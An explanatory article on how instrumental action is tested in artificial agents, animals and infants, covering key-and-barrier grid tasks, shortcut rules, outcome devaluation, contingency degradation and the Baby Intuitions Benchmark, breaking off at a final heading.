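# Instrumental action in artificial agents: barrier and key tests, and the simple rules that can pass them

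## What an instrumental action is and how it is tested

An instrumental action is one that an agent takes because it brings about a condition needed for a further goal. For example, people open a drawer to get a spoon, or look for the car keys before walking to the car. Developmental psychologists study how infants come to produce and recognise these actions, and computer scientists study the same question in artificial agents, usually in very simple settings.

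One such setting is a grid seen from above, containing an agent, an object it seeks, a green barrier around the object, a key and a lock. Putting the key into the lock removes the barrier, so the agent walks away from the object to collect the key, carries it to the lock and then goes to the object. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced this scene in a set of observer tests modelled on infant experiments.

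Fetching the key is the instrumental action here, provided that the agent fetches it because of what it makes possible. That reason is hard to establish, since an agent that simply liked keys would make the same trip, though it would keep making it after someone removed the barrier. Most of these tests try to detect means-end reasoning, which is choosing an action by working out what it makes possible. In *The goal trumps the means*, Gerson and Woodward, who trained eight-month-old infants to pull a cloth to get a toy, say that the infant must begin the first step with the goal already in mind. This ability is a different subject from the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that many different goals would lead an AI to seek power. Instrumental behaviour in a test does not by itself confirm that thesis, as *Instrumental Choices* (2026) notes about its own benchmark.

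Whether a step is needed depends on what else the agent could do. If the barrier had a gap on its far side, using the key would be one of two ways in, and a sensible agent would compare the two routes. According to *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (2022), most accounts of practical reasoning use only necessary means as examples, although an agent may have several sufficient means and no necessary one. Test designers have a good reason to keep this simplification, because closing every gap makes the key the only way in and leaves no dispute about the right answer.

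### Barriers, keys and blocked goals

The oldest form of the task puts a barrier between an animal and something it can see. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, counted at least 127 such studies on at least 96 species. To get round a fence, the animal must move away from food it can see instead of going straight towards it. Many species do better with an opaque barrier than with an almost identical transparent one, which suggests that they know the way round but fail to stop themselves from reaching directly for the food. If the food drops out of sight along the route, the animal must also remember where it was. A detour therefore tests self-restraint at least as much as reasoning, and an animal could fail for lack of either.

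To remove a barrier, an agent must act on an object that is not its goal. In the Farama Foundation's *Blocked Unlock Pickup*, one of the MiniGrid simulations researchers use to train artificial agents, a box is in another room behind a locked door, and a ball is in front of the door. To reach the box, the agent must first move the ball, which matters only because it is in the way, and then unlock the door with a key.

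A key separates the preparatory step even further from the goal, since it can be anywhere and need not resemble the goal. In the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green square. It earns a reward only at the square, so it gets no signal that picking up the key is progress and has to connect the two events itself. The foundation's *Key Corridor* hides the key in another room, so the agent must also search for it.

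Distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress in such tasks. In a version of the grid scene laid out as a corridor of numbered cells, the object is at cell 0, the barrier at cell 1, the agent at cell 6, a lock in the wall at cell 9 and the key at cell 11. Counting only moves, the full solution takes 16: 5 to the key, 2 back to the lock and 9 to the object. An agent that heads straight for the object is stopped by the barrier at cell 2. It has covered two thirds of the distance to the object but needs 20 moves to finish, four more than at the start.

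*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), which tests AI models in mazes with keys, doors and switches, avoids this trap by scoring progress as

p = 1 − d(s_T) / d(s_0),

where d is the smallest number of actions still needed from a given state, s_0 is the starting state and s_T is the state in which the attempt ends. By this measure the agent at the barrier scores 1 − 20/16, or −0.25. An agent that has just reached the key scores 1 − 11/16, or 0.31, although it stands almost twice as far from the object as when it began.

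In the remaining form of the task, something blocks the goal or the usual route to it, and there is no key. The agent must change course or settle for another goal. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) illustrates the change of course with a maze that has a short, a medium and a long path to the reward. A boulder blocks either the short path alone or both the short and medium paths. An animal that has only learned from experience how good each path is will try the medium path next in both cases, whereas an animal with a map of the maze can tell from the boulder's position when only the long path remains. If fixed walls surround the object on every side, it makes sense for the agent to go for a second-best object. To do this, it must recognise that it cannot open the way, and it must be able to rank the remaining options.

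### Watching an agent and acting as one

Any of these scenes can be used in an observer test or an actor test. In an observer test, the system watches an agent, and its score depends on which behaviour surprises it. In an actor test, the system itself must act to reach the goal.

Observer tests of this kind use violation of expectation, a method that compares an observer's surprise at a plausible and an implausible outcome. Infants tend to look longer at the implausible one, so testers measure their surprise by looking time. For a neural network, testers use the error in its prediction of the next video frame or action. If the grid scene has no barrier, a competent observer should be more surprised when the agent walks to the key than when it walks to the object.

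Success in one kind of test, watching or acting, does not imply success in the other. An observer only has to rank two films, whereas an actor has to produce the whole sequence and resist taking the direct route. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) report the psychologist Renée Baillargeon's argument that infants under eight months can tell possible means-end sequences from impossible ones but cannot perform them. Shinskey and Munakata (2001), however, hold that difficulty with means-end sequences cannot be the only reason infants fail on some tasks and succeed on others.

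Language models show a similar gap between what they predict and what they do, and poor motor control cannot explain it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. But it scored 0.97 points a round less than the best reply would have, where a win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Random play would have fallen short by 1 point a round.

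More recent models still show a gap between knowing what a partner knows and acting on it. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them household tasks in a simulator, where each agent held private information and could send few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45.0 per cent of questions about what a partner knew, yet no model completed any task in all three of its attempts. Part of that gap is by design, because the harder tasks were generated mostly from examples that current models had failed. On the easier half, Gemini-Flash showed the reverse pattern, succeeding in 42.5 per cent of its attempts but correctly answering only 27.5 per cent of the questions.

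Both experiments concern partners and opponents, so they are evidence about keys only by analogy. But the same separation could plausibly occur in the grid, where an agent that has practiced fetching keys for thousands of rounds may have no expectation about what another agent will do with one.

### Two opposite rules

A shortcut heuristic is a simple rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They suspect that all learning systems, including biological ones, are prone to shortcuts.

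Two opposite rules, "always go to the goal" and "always fetch the key," cause most of the problems in tests with keys and barriers. Both ignore the barrier, yet either can earn full marks on a test that contains only one kind of scene. The Farama Foundation's key-and-door task requires the key in every episode, so an agent that fetches it without checking the barrier is never penalized. An agent that never looked at keys would do equally well on a test in which the barrier never stood in the way.

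What catches both is a needed/not-needed pair: two scenes alike except that the intermediate step is required in one and pointless in the other.

| Rule | Barrier encloses the object | Barrier stands off to one side | Whole pair right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the goal | wrong | right | no |
| Always fetch the key | right | wrong | no |
| Fetch the key only if the barrier blocks the way | right | right | yes |

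The scoring method matters as much as the scenes. Many benchmarks average a task's separately scored conditions, or sub-tests, into one task score. If the two kinds of scene are equally common, each blind rule scores 50% on this average. If the tester gives credit only when a system gets both scenes in a pair right, each blind rule scores zero, and a system that tosses a coin in each scene scores 25%.

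The two scenes also have to be similar enough. If the scene where the key is not needed has no barrier, a system can pass both scenes by following the rule "fetch the key whenever a barrier is in view", and the tester learns only that the system detects barriers. That rule fails if both scenes contain the barrier but it surrounds the object in only one.

Whether a tool is needed also depends on the agent. A weaker language model may need a tool for a problem that a stronger one solves unaided, so *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity separately for each model, based on that model's performance. It found that most mismatches between need and use arose in the step from judging whether a tool was needed to acting on that judgment.

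In an actor test, an agent may take a pointless action and still reach the goal, so its success rate will not reflect the waste. Even a score that counts steps may change very little. The key-and-door task gives a score of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for success and 0 for failure. If the designers left the door open and an agent fetched the key anyway, a side trip using 5 per cent of the step limit would lower its score by 0.045.

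In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) observed a language model taking an unnecessary step before acting. The model had a list of which keys worked, and it could either open a door immediately or first make an inspection that could only repeat the list. It inspected first in 14 of 48 sessions, but in none of 48 matched sessions where a short, irrelevant exchange about penguins came before the request. The door opened in every session, so task completion alone would not show the difference.

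Training can also install a rule much like "always fetch the key". In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on factual questions, which require web search, and on mathematics, which requires running code. They attached a meaningless tag to the factual questions, then put it on school mathematics problems, where searching is useless. With one such tag, the agents searched on 40.1 per cent of the problems, against 0.9 per cent of the same problems without it, while accuracy hardly changed (83.0 against 84.4 per cent). Tags that hinted at code produced little or no comparable misuse of the code tool. Unlike in the key scenes, the tool is useless in both versions of each problem and only the cue changes, so the comparison isolates what triggers the step.

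### Four sources of the same movement

A system that passes well-made pairs fetches the key when it needs the key. Passing does not establish how the system does this, because quite different processes can send an agent to a key.

Reflexive (Pavlovian) approach is automatic movement towards whatever predicts something good, whether or not the movement helps. A trained habit is a response that past reward has tied to a stimulus. The sight of an enclosed object triggers the walk to the key, regardless of the object's current value. An agent that uses a learned link between action and outcome fetches the key because it knows that the key removes the barrier and it now wants what is behind it. Planning over a model of the world means simulating how different sequences of actions would change the scene and choosing the best, which allows an agent to put together a route it has never taken. Dolan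 and Dayan treat planning as the computational counterpart of control by action and outcome. They also describe intermediate forms between planning and habit, so actual behaviour may not fit a single category.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes both in its causal relationship to its consequences and in the value of those consequences. Outcome devaluation tests the response to value. The experimenter makes a reward worthless after training and checks whether the action that used to earn it stops. In the grid, the experimenter would spoil the object and watch whether the agent still goes for the key. To test the response to causal changes, the experimenter could disconnect the lock.

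An agent that keeps acting after the outcome has lost its value, or after the action has stopped causing it, may be acting from habit. It may also be confused, forgetful or unable to combine what it knows with what it wants, so Balleine and Dezfouli object to treating every failure on these tests as proof of habit. Passing the devaluation test doesn't rule out a reflex, because reflexes, unlike habits, often weaken when the outcome loses its value. An agent that stops fetching the key after devaluation could therefore still have been approaching it by reflex. Reflexes, like habits, don't depend on whether the action causes the outcome, so the experimenter also has to change that causal link to find out.

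## Animal and infant experiments that separate learned action from reflex

An experiment can reverse the link between an action and its outcome, so that walking towards the goal drives the goal away. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested this with 40 hungry chicks, which were four days old when training began and had hardly walked before. They learned to eat from a food cup and then had to reach it along a straight alley. Photocells tracked each chick while a motor moved the cup in the direction the chick was walking. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for 20 chicks, and half as far for 20 controls.

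If the cup starts at a distance g and a chick in the first group walks a distance x towards it, the cup moves 2x and the gap grows to g + x. To eat, this chick must walk a distance g away from the cup, which then catches up with it. For a control chick the gap shrinks to g − x/2, so the chick reaches the food after walking 2g. From the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm from the cup, the control chicks had to walk twice as far as the first group, so the direction rather than the distance made the reversed task harder.

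Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and had a minute to reach the food in each trial. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. The control chicks reached the food on 99 and 94 per cent of trials in these two conditions, and the reversed chicks on 35 and 22 per cent. The reversed chicks ran after the cup, some so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger switched off the motor, and every group succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the reversed chicks had not failed because they were too weak or not interested enough in the food.

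One chick largely solved the reversed task. It stood sideways, stretched its neck so that it was looking above the cup, and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape on the wall was straight in front of it. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, but whenever it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away like the other chicks. Hershberger concluded that a chick selects what to approach, while its leg movements follow automatically from what it sees. This conclusion is limited to walking in very inexperienced chicks, and Hershberger allowed that longer exposure might have corrected the error.

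An omission schedule applies the same logic to a single response by delivering the reward unless the animal responds. The best-known example uses a response key, which is a disc on the wall that lights up, not a key for a lock. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit the disc before each delivery of grain, which came whether or not the pigeon pecked. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the disc at least once in 160 trials.

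Williams and Williams (1969) then cancelled the grain whenever the bird pecked the lit disc, so a pigeon that pecked in order to get grain should have stopped. The birds never stopped completely, and only one of them collected more than 90 per cent of the available rewards, according to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*. In that paper's computer model of the experiment, the persistent peckers lose almost half of the 50 rewards in each session.

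The pigeons may have been acting on earlier learning, since a bird that feeds itself has always had to approach food and peck at it. In *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, Woodruff and Starr (1978) tested this by force-feeding chicks from hatching, so that approaching food had never been followed by eating. The chicks still approached a lit disc that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it. They did not do so when the disc signalled sand.

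The omission rule does have some effect on pigeons. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared a red disc, on which pecking cancelled the food, with a white disc, on which pecking made no difference, and matched how often food followed each. The matching is needed because every peck at the red disc also makes it a less reliable signal of food, and a less reliable signal attracts less pecking. When food followed both discs equally often, the birds were still sensitive to the rule, though it did not stop them from pecking.

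### Opposite movements for the same signal

Bidirectional control rewards opposite movements in different animals to test whether pairing a signal with food is enough to produce a movement. If it is, animals that get the same signal and the same food should all make the same movement. In 1932 G. C. Grindley sounded a buzzer to guinea pigs and gave some a bite of carrot for turning their heads to the left and others for turning to the right. Each group learned to turn in the direction that was rewarded. Both groups had the same buzzer and carrot, so only the relation between turning and carrot can explain why they differed.

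The result does not show that the guinea pigs were thinking of the carrot. Turning left at the buzzer could be a habit formed by reward, which would continue even if the animals came to find carrots disgusting.

Bidirectional control is also much less informative when the response is walking somewhere. Yin, Ostlund and Balleine, in *Reward-guided learning beyond dopamine in the nucleus accumbens* (2008), give the example of a rat that turns left in a T-shaped maze to get food. The rat may have learned to turn left, or it may be approaching a landmark that it associates with food. If the experimenter moves the food to the other arm and the rat follows, it may have learned that a different landmark now goes with food, without learning what turning achieves. Yin and colleagues call mazes and simple locomotor tasks "particularly perilous" for studying goal-directed action. The same caution applies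 to the grid scene with the key and the lock, where nearly everything the agent does is walking to a place.

Even responses made with a paw can leave unwanted cues behind. In experiments on imitation, rats watched another rat push a joystick left or right for food and then got the joystick themselves. The observers tended to push in the direction they had seen, apparently because the first rat had left an attractive smell or taste on one side of the stick, rather than because they were imitating it. When experimenters turned the joystick 180 degrees before the observers' turn, the observers pushed the opposite way.

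### Making the reward worthless

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) gave the first clear evidence that rats press a lever because of the food it produces. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without having to do anything. Adams and Dickinson then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the other half an aversion to the other food. When the rats next had access to the lever, it produced no food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the rest.

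The rats received no food during the test, so they could not learn from pressing the lever that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they had learned earlier about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The control rats had also acquired an aversion, to food they had eaten in the same sessions or on alternating days, so general illness or distrust of food could not explain the difference between the groups. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

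A reflex that weakens when the reward loses value could still explain this result, if the lever attracted the rats as the lit disc attracts pigeons. In 1996 Anthony Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility by combining devaluation with bidirectional control. Their rats pushed a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Approach to the pole cannot explain the change, since both pushes used the same pole.

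Practice can remove this sensitivity. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams allowed some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food. The rats with less training cut back their pressing, while those with more training kept pressing at about the same rate as rats whose food had not been devalued. Goal-directed actions can therefore become habits. In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes this change as a shift of control from an action's consequences to the stimuli that precede it, especially the place where the animal was trained.

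The amount of training is only one influence on whether an action becomes a habit. Rats tend to remain sensitive to the food's value for longer when food depends on the number of presses, so that faster pressing earns more, and they form habits more readily when food becomes available after a varying interval and extra presses gain little. In people, the effect of overtraining has been hard to reproduce. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to create habits in the laboratory by extended practice. The number of training rounds is therefore a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit, and an experimenter has to test for it.

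Brain damage provides separate evidence for two processes. As Balleine describes, rats with damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, keep responding after the reward has lost its value. When the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum is disabled instead, rats remain sensitive to the reward's value even after extensive training. Habits can also be reversed in healthy rats, which quickly become goal-directed again when a press starts to produce something unpleasant.

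### Rewards that come anyway

Contingency degradation leaves the reward as good as ever and makes the action unnecessary. Its usual measure is the difference

ΔP = p(O|A) − p(O|no A),

where p(O|A) is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts and p(O|no A) its probability when the animal doesn't. Suppose that in any second a press brings a pellet with probability 0.1 and doing nothing never does. ΔP is then 0.1. If the experimenter starts delivering free pellets with probability 0.1 in the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to zero. Pressing is still followed by food exactly as often as before, but it no longer makes any difference. If free pellets become more frequent still, ΔP turns negative and every press costs the animal food, as on an omission schedule.

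L. J. Hammond introduced this method in 1980 with thirsty rats that pressed a lever for water. They pressed much less once water was equally likely whether they pressed or not. This is hard to explain by a process that simply strengthens whatever comes just before a reward, because presses still earned water at the old rate.

Free rewards might also reduce responding by filling the animal up or keeping it busy eating, so later experimenters trained each animal on two actions with different rewards and then gave away only one of the rewards. Balleine reports that animals perform the action whose reward has become free less, but don't change how much they perform the other. General fullness would have reduced both. An animal can still tire of one particular food, so the experimenter has to check that it wants the free one as much as before.

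Pigeons, which do badly on omission schedules, often pass a version of this test. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* reviews experiments in which pigeons first pecked for food at intervals and then received food at similar intervals regardless of what they did. Their pecking often fell close to zero. The results probably differ because the disc in the omission experiments lit up just before food was due, which signalled food, whereas a disc that is lit all the time gives no such signal. If that is right, whether pecking is instrumental depends on the experiment, since the same peck can be an automatic response to a signal in one and depend on its consequences in another.

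Yin and colleagues noted in 2008 that data were lacking on how firmly habits resist such causal changes. Their clearest illustration of a reflex that persists despite its consequences comes from Sheffield (1965), who played dogs a tone before food but withheld the food whenever a dog salivated during the tone. Over more than 800 trials, the dogs learned to salivate and kept doing so, even though they missed most of the food they could have had.

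### When to speak of beliefs and desires

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend their 1990 argument that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it rests on both. Their belief criterion requires the action to depend on a belief that it causes access to the outcome, which experimenters can test by changing what the action causes. Their desire criterion requires the action to depend on a desire for the outcome, tested by changing the outcome's value. A moderately trained rat's lever pressing meets both criteria. Hershberger's chicks fail the belief criterion, even though their walking towards food may look sensible.

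The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always give up some other assumption instead. Heyes and Dickinson agree, and give an example from Dickinson's own work. Suppose that rats learn to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty. Their pressing changes only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty, and so had a chance to find out what it is worth to them in that state. An experimenter who skipped this step, expecting thirst alone to change the rats' desire for the solution, would wrongly conclude that the pressing had nothing to do with desire. Heyes and Dickinson answer that no scientific test is immune to such errors, and that people are so ready to see purpose in behaviour, even in sunflowers turning to the light, that there must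 be some conditions under which they would withdraw the explanation.

Allen and Bekoff also reinterpreted the chicks' behaviour. Running at the cup ended in food on roughly 30 per cent of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that running at it works. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule. When the bird pecks the disc it gets no food, so the disc stops being a signal for food and the pecking dies out. Food then returns, the disc becomes a signal again, and the pecking resumes. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. It starts pecking again because it got food by not pecking, which is the opposite of the experience needed to sustain a belief that pecking brings food.

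This is a good reply about pigeons, though the published record covers only one bird. It is less decisive for the chicks. The group for which only the cup moved first improved and then got worse, but Hershberger explained this differently. In his account, the chicks had learned to walk to the glitter tape, which marked where they would meet the cup, and as they grew more skilful they began turning to the cup too soon.

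Another disagreement concerns mental states that do not work through practical reasoning. Allen and Bekoff suggest that a bee's map of its surroundings, or a predator's image of its prey, might have content even if no behaviour passes the two tests. Heyes and Dickinson concede that such states could exist but ask how anyone could recognise them. They point out that evolution fits behaviour to an animal's normal surroundings, so reflexes look rational there too. An experimenter can tell reflex from reason only in a situation where the normal relations no longer hold. That argument supports strange experiments like the moving cup, even for readers who do not care about the word "belief".

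Some psychologists would rather avoid the word "goal". Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, proposes a deliberately sparse account in which a goal is a set of criteria. Stored records of actions and their effects compete, and the one that best fits the criteria is selected. The two laboratory tests are equally usable under this account because it also requires the agent to have linked its action to an effect.

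### Detours, traps and strings

Barrier and tool tasks are closer to the grid scene with the key. Researchers have mostly checked these tasks differently, either by changing the apparatus so that the crucial step no longer helps or by removing the feedback that might guide an animal through it.

Comparing transparent and opaque barriers addresses one explanation of failure, that the animal does not know the way round. Success can also have simpler explanations. A chick behind a U-shaped barrier may push at it, wander about and happen to reach the open end, where it could find its companions by their sound and smell. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) raised this possibility and tested it by watching what chicks did once the goal was out of sight. Two-day-old chicks saw the goal through a window at the end of a corridor and could leave through openings on either side, into compartments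 that led towards the goal or away from it. Most turned towards the goal, which meant turning left after one exit and right after the other. Wandering or a fixed habit of turning to one side would not explain this result.

These chicks were even younger than Hershberger's, yet they left a visible goal when his could not. His own comparison with detours suggests a reason. Going round an ordinary barrier takes the animal away from the tempting goal. In his alley, the cup came closer the better a chick was doing, which made it harder not to lunge.

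The trap-tube is a transparent tube with food inside and a pit in the middle. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the pit. Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this problem to four capuchin monkeys in 1994. Only one learned to solve it reliably. She might have understood the pit, or she might have used the rule "put the stick in at the end farther from the food", which always works. To test this, they turned the tube over so that the pit was on top and could not catch the food. She kept using the far end, as she would if she were following the rule.

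This needed/not-needed pair has a weakness that such pairs often share. With the pit on top, the precaution is pointless, but the animal loses nothing by taking it. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave adult humans similar problems and found that they too tended to avoid a trap that could no longer work. This does not show that the adults failed to understand holes. Amanda Seed and colleagues (2006) improved the design with tubes that had two pits, only one of which could trap the food, so that avoiding the wrong one lost the reward. Seven of eight rooks learned the first version. When the researchers changed the tube so that the familiar visual cue no longer identified the right side, only one of the seven still succeeded.

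In string-pulling experiments, a piece of meat hangs from a perch on a long string. To reach it, a bird has to pull up a length of string, hold it down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some ravens and crows do so almost at once. A simple explanation is that each pull brings the meat visibly nearer, so the bird only needs to repeat the action that just worked. In 2010 Alex Taylor and colleagues tested this with New Caledonian crows by limiting how well they could see the meat as they pulled. Crows without experience of strings either failed or succeeded by trial and error, and experienced crows became less efficient. When a mirror let them see the meat, two inexperienced crows did as well as the experienced group.

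The mirror is a strong control because it restored the feedback without changing the string. The result suggests that a bird can complete a long sequence without planning it, as long as each step brings visible progress. Fetching a key doesn't bring visible progress at first, because the agent has to move away from the object.

An animal may also have learned each step separately and combine them only at the test. In the early twentieth century, Wolfgang Köhler saw chimpanzees move a box under a hanging banana and climb on it, and took this as a sign of insight. Robert Epstein and colleagues (1984) trained pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. They also let the birds learn that jumping at the banana was useless. At the test, the banana was out of reach and the box stood elsewhere. The pigeons looked back and forth between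 the two, pushed the box towards the banana, climbed up and pecked.

The control pigeons had missed parts of this training. Birds that had learned to climb and peck but not to push did not solve the problem, and birds that had learned to push without a target pushed the box about aimlessly. The solution therefore depended on what the pigeons had practised, which undermines the use of a sudden solution as proof of insight. However, the pigeons had never been rewarded for the whole sequence, and something had to direct their pushing towards the banana when there was no spot on the floor. A useful further test would place the banana low enough to peck from the floor. A pigeon that pushed the box in order to reach the banana should then leave the box alone.

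### Infants who clear the way

Infants pose a related problem, because they enjoy handling almost anything. A baby who pulls a cloth and gets the toy on its far end may only have been playing with the cloth. In experiments from the 1980s onwards, Peter Willatts added a control condition in which the toy sat beside the cloth, so pulling could not bring it closer. In one version, nine-month-olds also had to move a foam block to reach the cloth. When the toy was on the cloth, they tended to push the block aside without playing with it, pull the cloth and take the toy. When the toy was beside the cloth, they were more likely to play with the block and less likely to pull the cloth.

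The block, cloth and toy were present in both conditions, so a liking for any of them cannot explain the difference. Visible progress does little to explain moving the block, which does not bring the toy any nearer. It better explains the cloth-pulling, because the toy moves with every tug, as the meat does on the string.

The ability seems to develop over only a few months. In a 1999 study, Willatts followed infants from six to eight months and scored both whether they got the toy and how. An attempt counted as intentional if the infant kept looking at the toy, pulled the cloth without stopping to play with it, and grasped the toy once it was within reach. Six-month-olds often got the toy, but mostly by accident, so counting successes alone would have overstated their ability. By eight months, intentional retrieval was common.

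The table sets out what an experimenter can conclude when an animal adjusts its behaviour in each kind of test.

| Test | What passing rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed consequences or omission: the usual response drives the reward away or cancels it | Automatic approach to whatever signals the reward | A new habit, or approach to a different cue; the old signal may also have lost its pull |
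| Bidirectional control: the same signal calls for opposite movements | A movement that comes from pairing the signal with the reward | Habit; approach to different landmarks if the response is walking |
| Outcome devaluation, tested without rewards | A habit that ignores what the reward is worth | A reflex that weakens along with the reward |
| Contingency degradation: the reward comes whether or not the animal acts | A reflex to the signal and, probably, a habit | Loss of appetite for the free reward; whether the animal plans ahead |
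| Making the step useless, as with the inverted trap or the toy beside the cloth | A liking for the step itself | A rule based on visible layout; harmless caution can also look like failure |
| Hiding progress, as with the string | Repeating whatever brings the reward visibly closer | Steps the animal has already practised |

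## Watching an agent use a key: the infant-based test

Infants who pull a cloth to get a toy are acting for themselves, but in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) the observer only watches an agent use a key. Gandhi and colleagues built the benchmark for computer models but designed it so that psychologists could later show the same kind of film to infants. When psychologists did this, the infants did not pass the key task.

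### Eight films and a test

Each episode starts with eight short films, called familiarisation trials, in which an agent on a 10-by-10 grid uses a triangular key to remove the green barrier around an object and then goes to the object. The object's position varies, but the agent needs the key every time. A test film then shows either a plausible or an implausible outcome. There are three sub-tests.

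| Sub-test | Plausible outcome | Implausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | Nothing blocks the object; the agent goes to the object | Nothing blocks the object; the agent goes to the key |
| Inconsequential barrier | A barrier is present but out of the way; the agent goes to the object | A barrier is present but out of the way; the agent goes to the key |
| Blocking barrier | The barrier blocks the object; the agent goes to the key | The barrier does not block the object; the agent goes to the key |

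In the blocking-barrier sub-test, the agent does the same thing in both films, and only the need for the key differs. The published descriptions don't make clear whether the barrier in the implausible film is missing or merely out of the way. In the first version of their paper, Gandhi and colleagues write that it "does not block the object", which suggests it is still there. In the final version, they refer to the barrier's presence or absence in the text, but to a barrier that is not blocking in a caption. This matters because an observer that expects the agent to go to the key whenever a barrier is in view gets the pair right if the barrier is missing from the implausible film, but has to guess if it is only out of the way.

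The designers combined the three sub-tests to expose such rules. "Always fetch the key" gives the wrong answer when the barrier is missing or inconsequential, and "fetch the key whenever a barrier is visible" fails when the barrier is inconsequential. "Always go to the goal" can't distinguish the two blocking-barrier films, because the agent goes to the key in both.

All three implausible films show an agent fetching a key it does not need. None shows an agent walking up to an enclosed object while the key lies unused. The task therefore measures whether an observer notices an unnecessary step, and only indirectly whether it notices a missing one.

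In infant experiments of this kind, the implausible outcome usually looks more like the familiarisation films than the plausible one does. An observer that is surprised by anything new will then wrongly find the plausible film more surprising. This safeguard works when the barrier is missing or inconsequential, because the implausible film repeats the familiar trip to the key. In the blocking-barrier sub-test, however, the plausible film repeats the familiar scene and the implausible film has a new layout, so an observer could get the right answer by reacting only to novelty. Success on that sub-test therefore means little unless the observer also passes the others.

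### From prediction error to a score

A network's surprise at a film is the largest prediction error it makes:

S(film) = max e_t,

where e_t is the prediction error at frame t and the maximum is over all frames of the test film. A pair counts as correct if S is larger for the implausible film than for the plausible one. A network that guesses gets 50 per cent right. Gandhi and colleagues generated 1,000 such pairs for each of the benchmark's five main tasks.

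Some of the networks predict the agent's next change of position, with the horizontal and vertical parts each scaled from −1 to 1. Suppose there is no barrier, the object is directly to the right, the key is directly to the left, and the network predicts a full step to the right. If the agent steps right, the error is 0. If it steps left, the horizontal part is off by 2 and the vertical part by 0, so the mean squared error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The network has ranked the pair correctly. The score would be the same if the errors were 0.50 for the step right and 0.51 for the step left, because the size of the difference does not count.

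Taking the largest error makes sense when a single step reveals the agent's choice, but it also lets one odd frame determine the result for a pair. When both films show the same scene, many oddities will affect them equally. The blocking-barrier films have different layouts, so a network could make a larger error in one of them for reasons unrelated to the key.

The designers also calculated a score that ignores the pairing and measures how well a network's surprise separates all the implausible films from all the plausible ones. Scoring well on this measure is harder because some layouts are less predictable than others. A network could rank every pair correctly, yet its surprise could still be higher for a plausible film in a less predictable layout than for an implausible film in a more predictable one.

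### Training with the barrier in a different place

Networks can learn about the grid world from 28,000 background episodes, all with plausible outcomes. In 4,000 of them a green barrier confines the agent and the key to a small part of the grid. The agent uses the key to get out and then goes to the object. In the test episodes the barrier encloses the object instead.

Gandhi and colleagues deliberately made the test different from training. They wanted a network to learn that green barriers stop movement and that the key removes them, and then to apply both facts to a new arrangement. If the arrangements had matched, a network might have passed by memorising a typical sequence of movements. They included the background episodes mainly to make the shapes and events familiar, as the opening minutes of a laboratory session do for an infant. They did not expect these episodes to be enough for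 a real understanding of agents, and they allow developers to use other training data or build in prior knowledge.

The mismatch also makes failure harder to interpret. When the barrier confines the agent, the key is close by and the agent reaches it quickly, so a network mostly has to predict the barrier disappearing and the walk to the object. At test, the trips to the key and the lock are much longer. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that this is why their video-predicting network had trouble with blocking barriers. A network might therefore fail because it has had little practice predicting long walks to keys, even if it has learned what keys do.

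The agent needs the key in all 4,000 of these episodes, so a network never sees an agent ignore a key it doesn't need. In the other 24,000 episodes, the agent simply goes to an object. This is by far the most common behavior for a network to learn to predict, and the prediction is also correct whenever the barrier is missing or inconsequential.

### From cloths to keys

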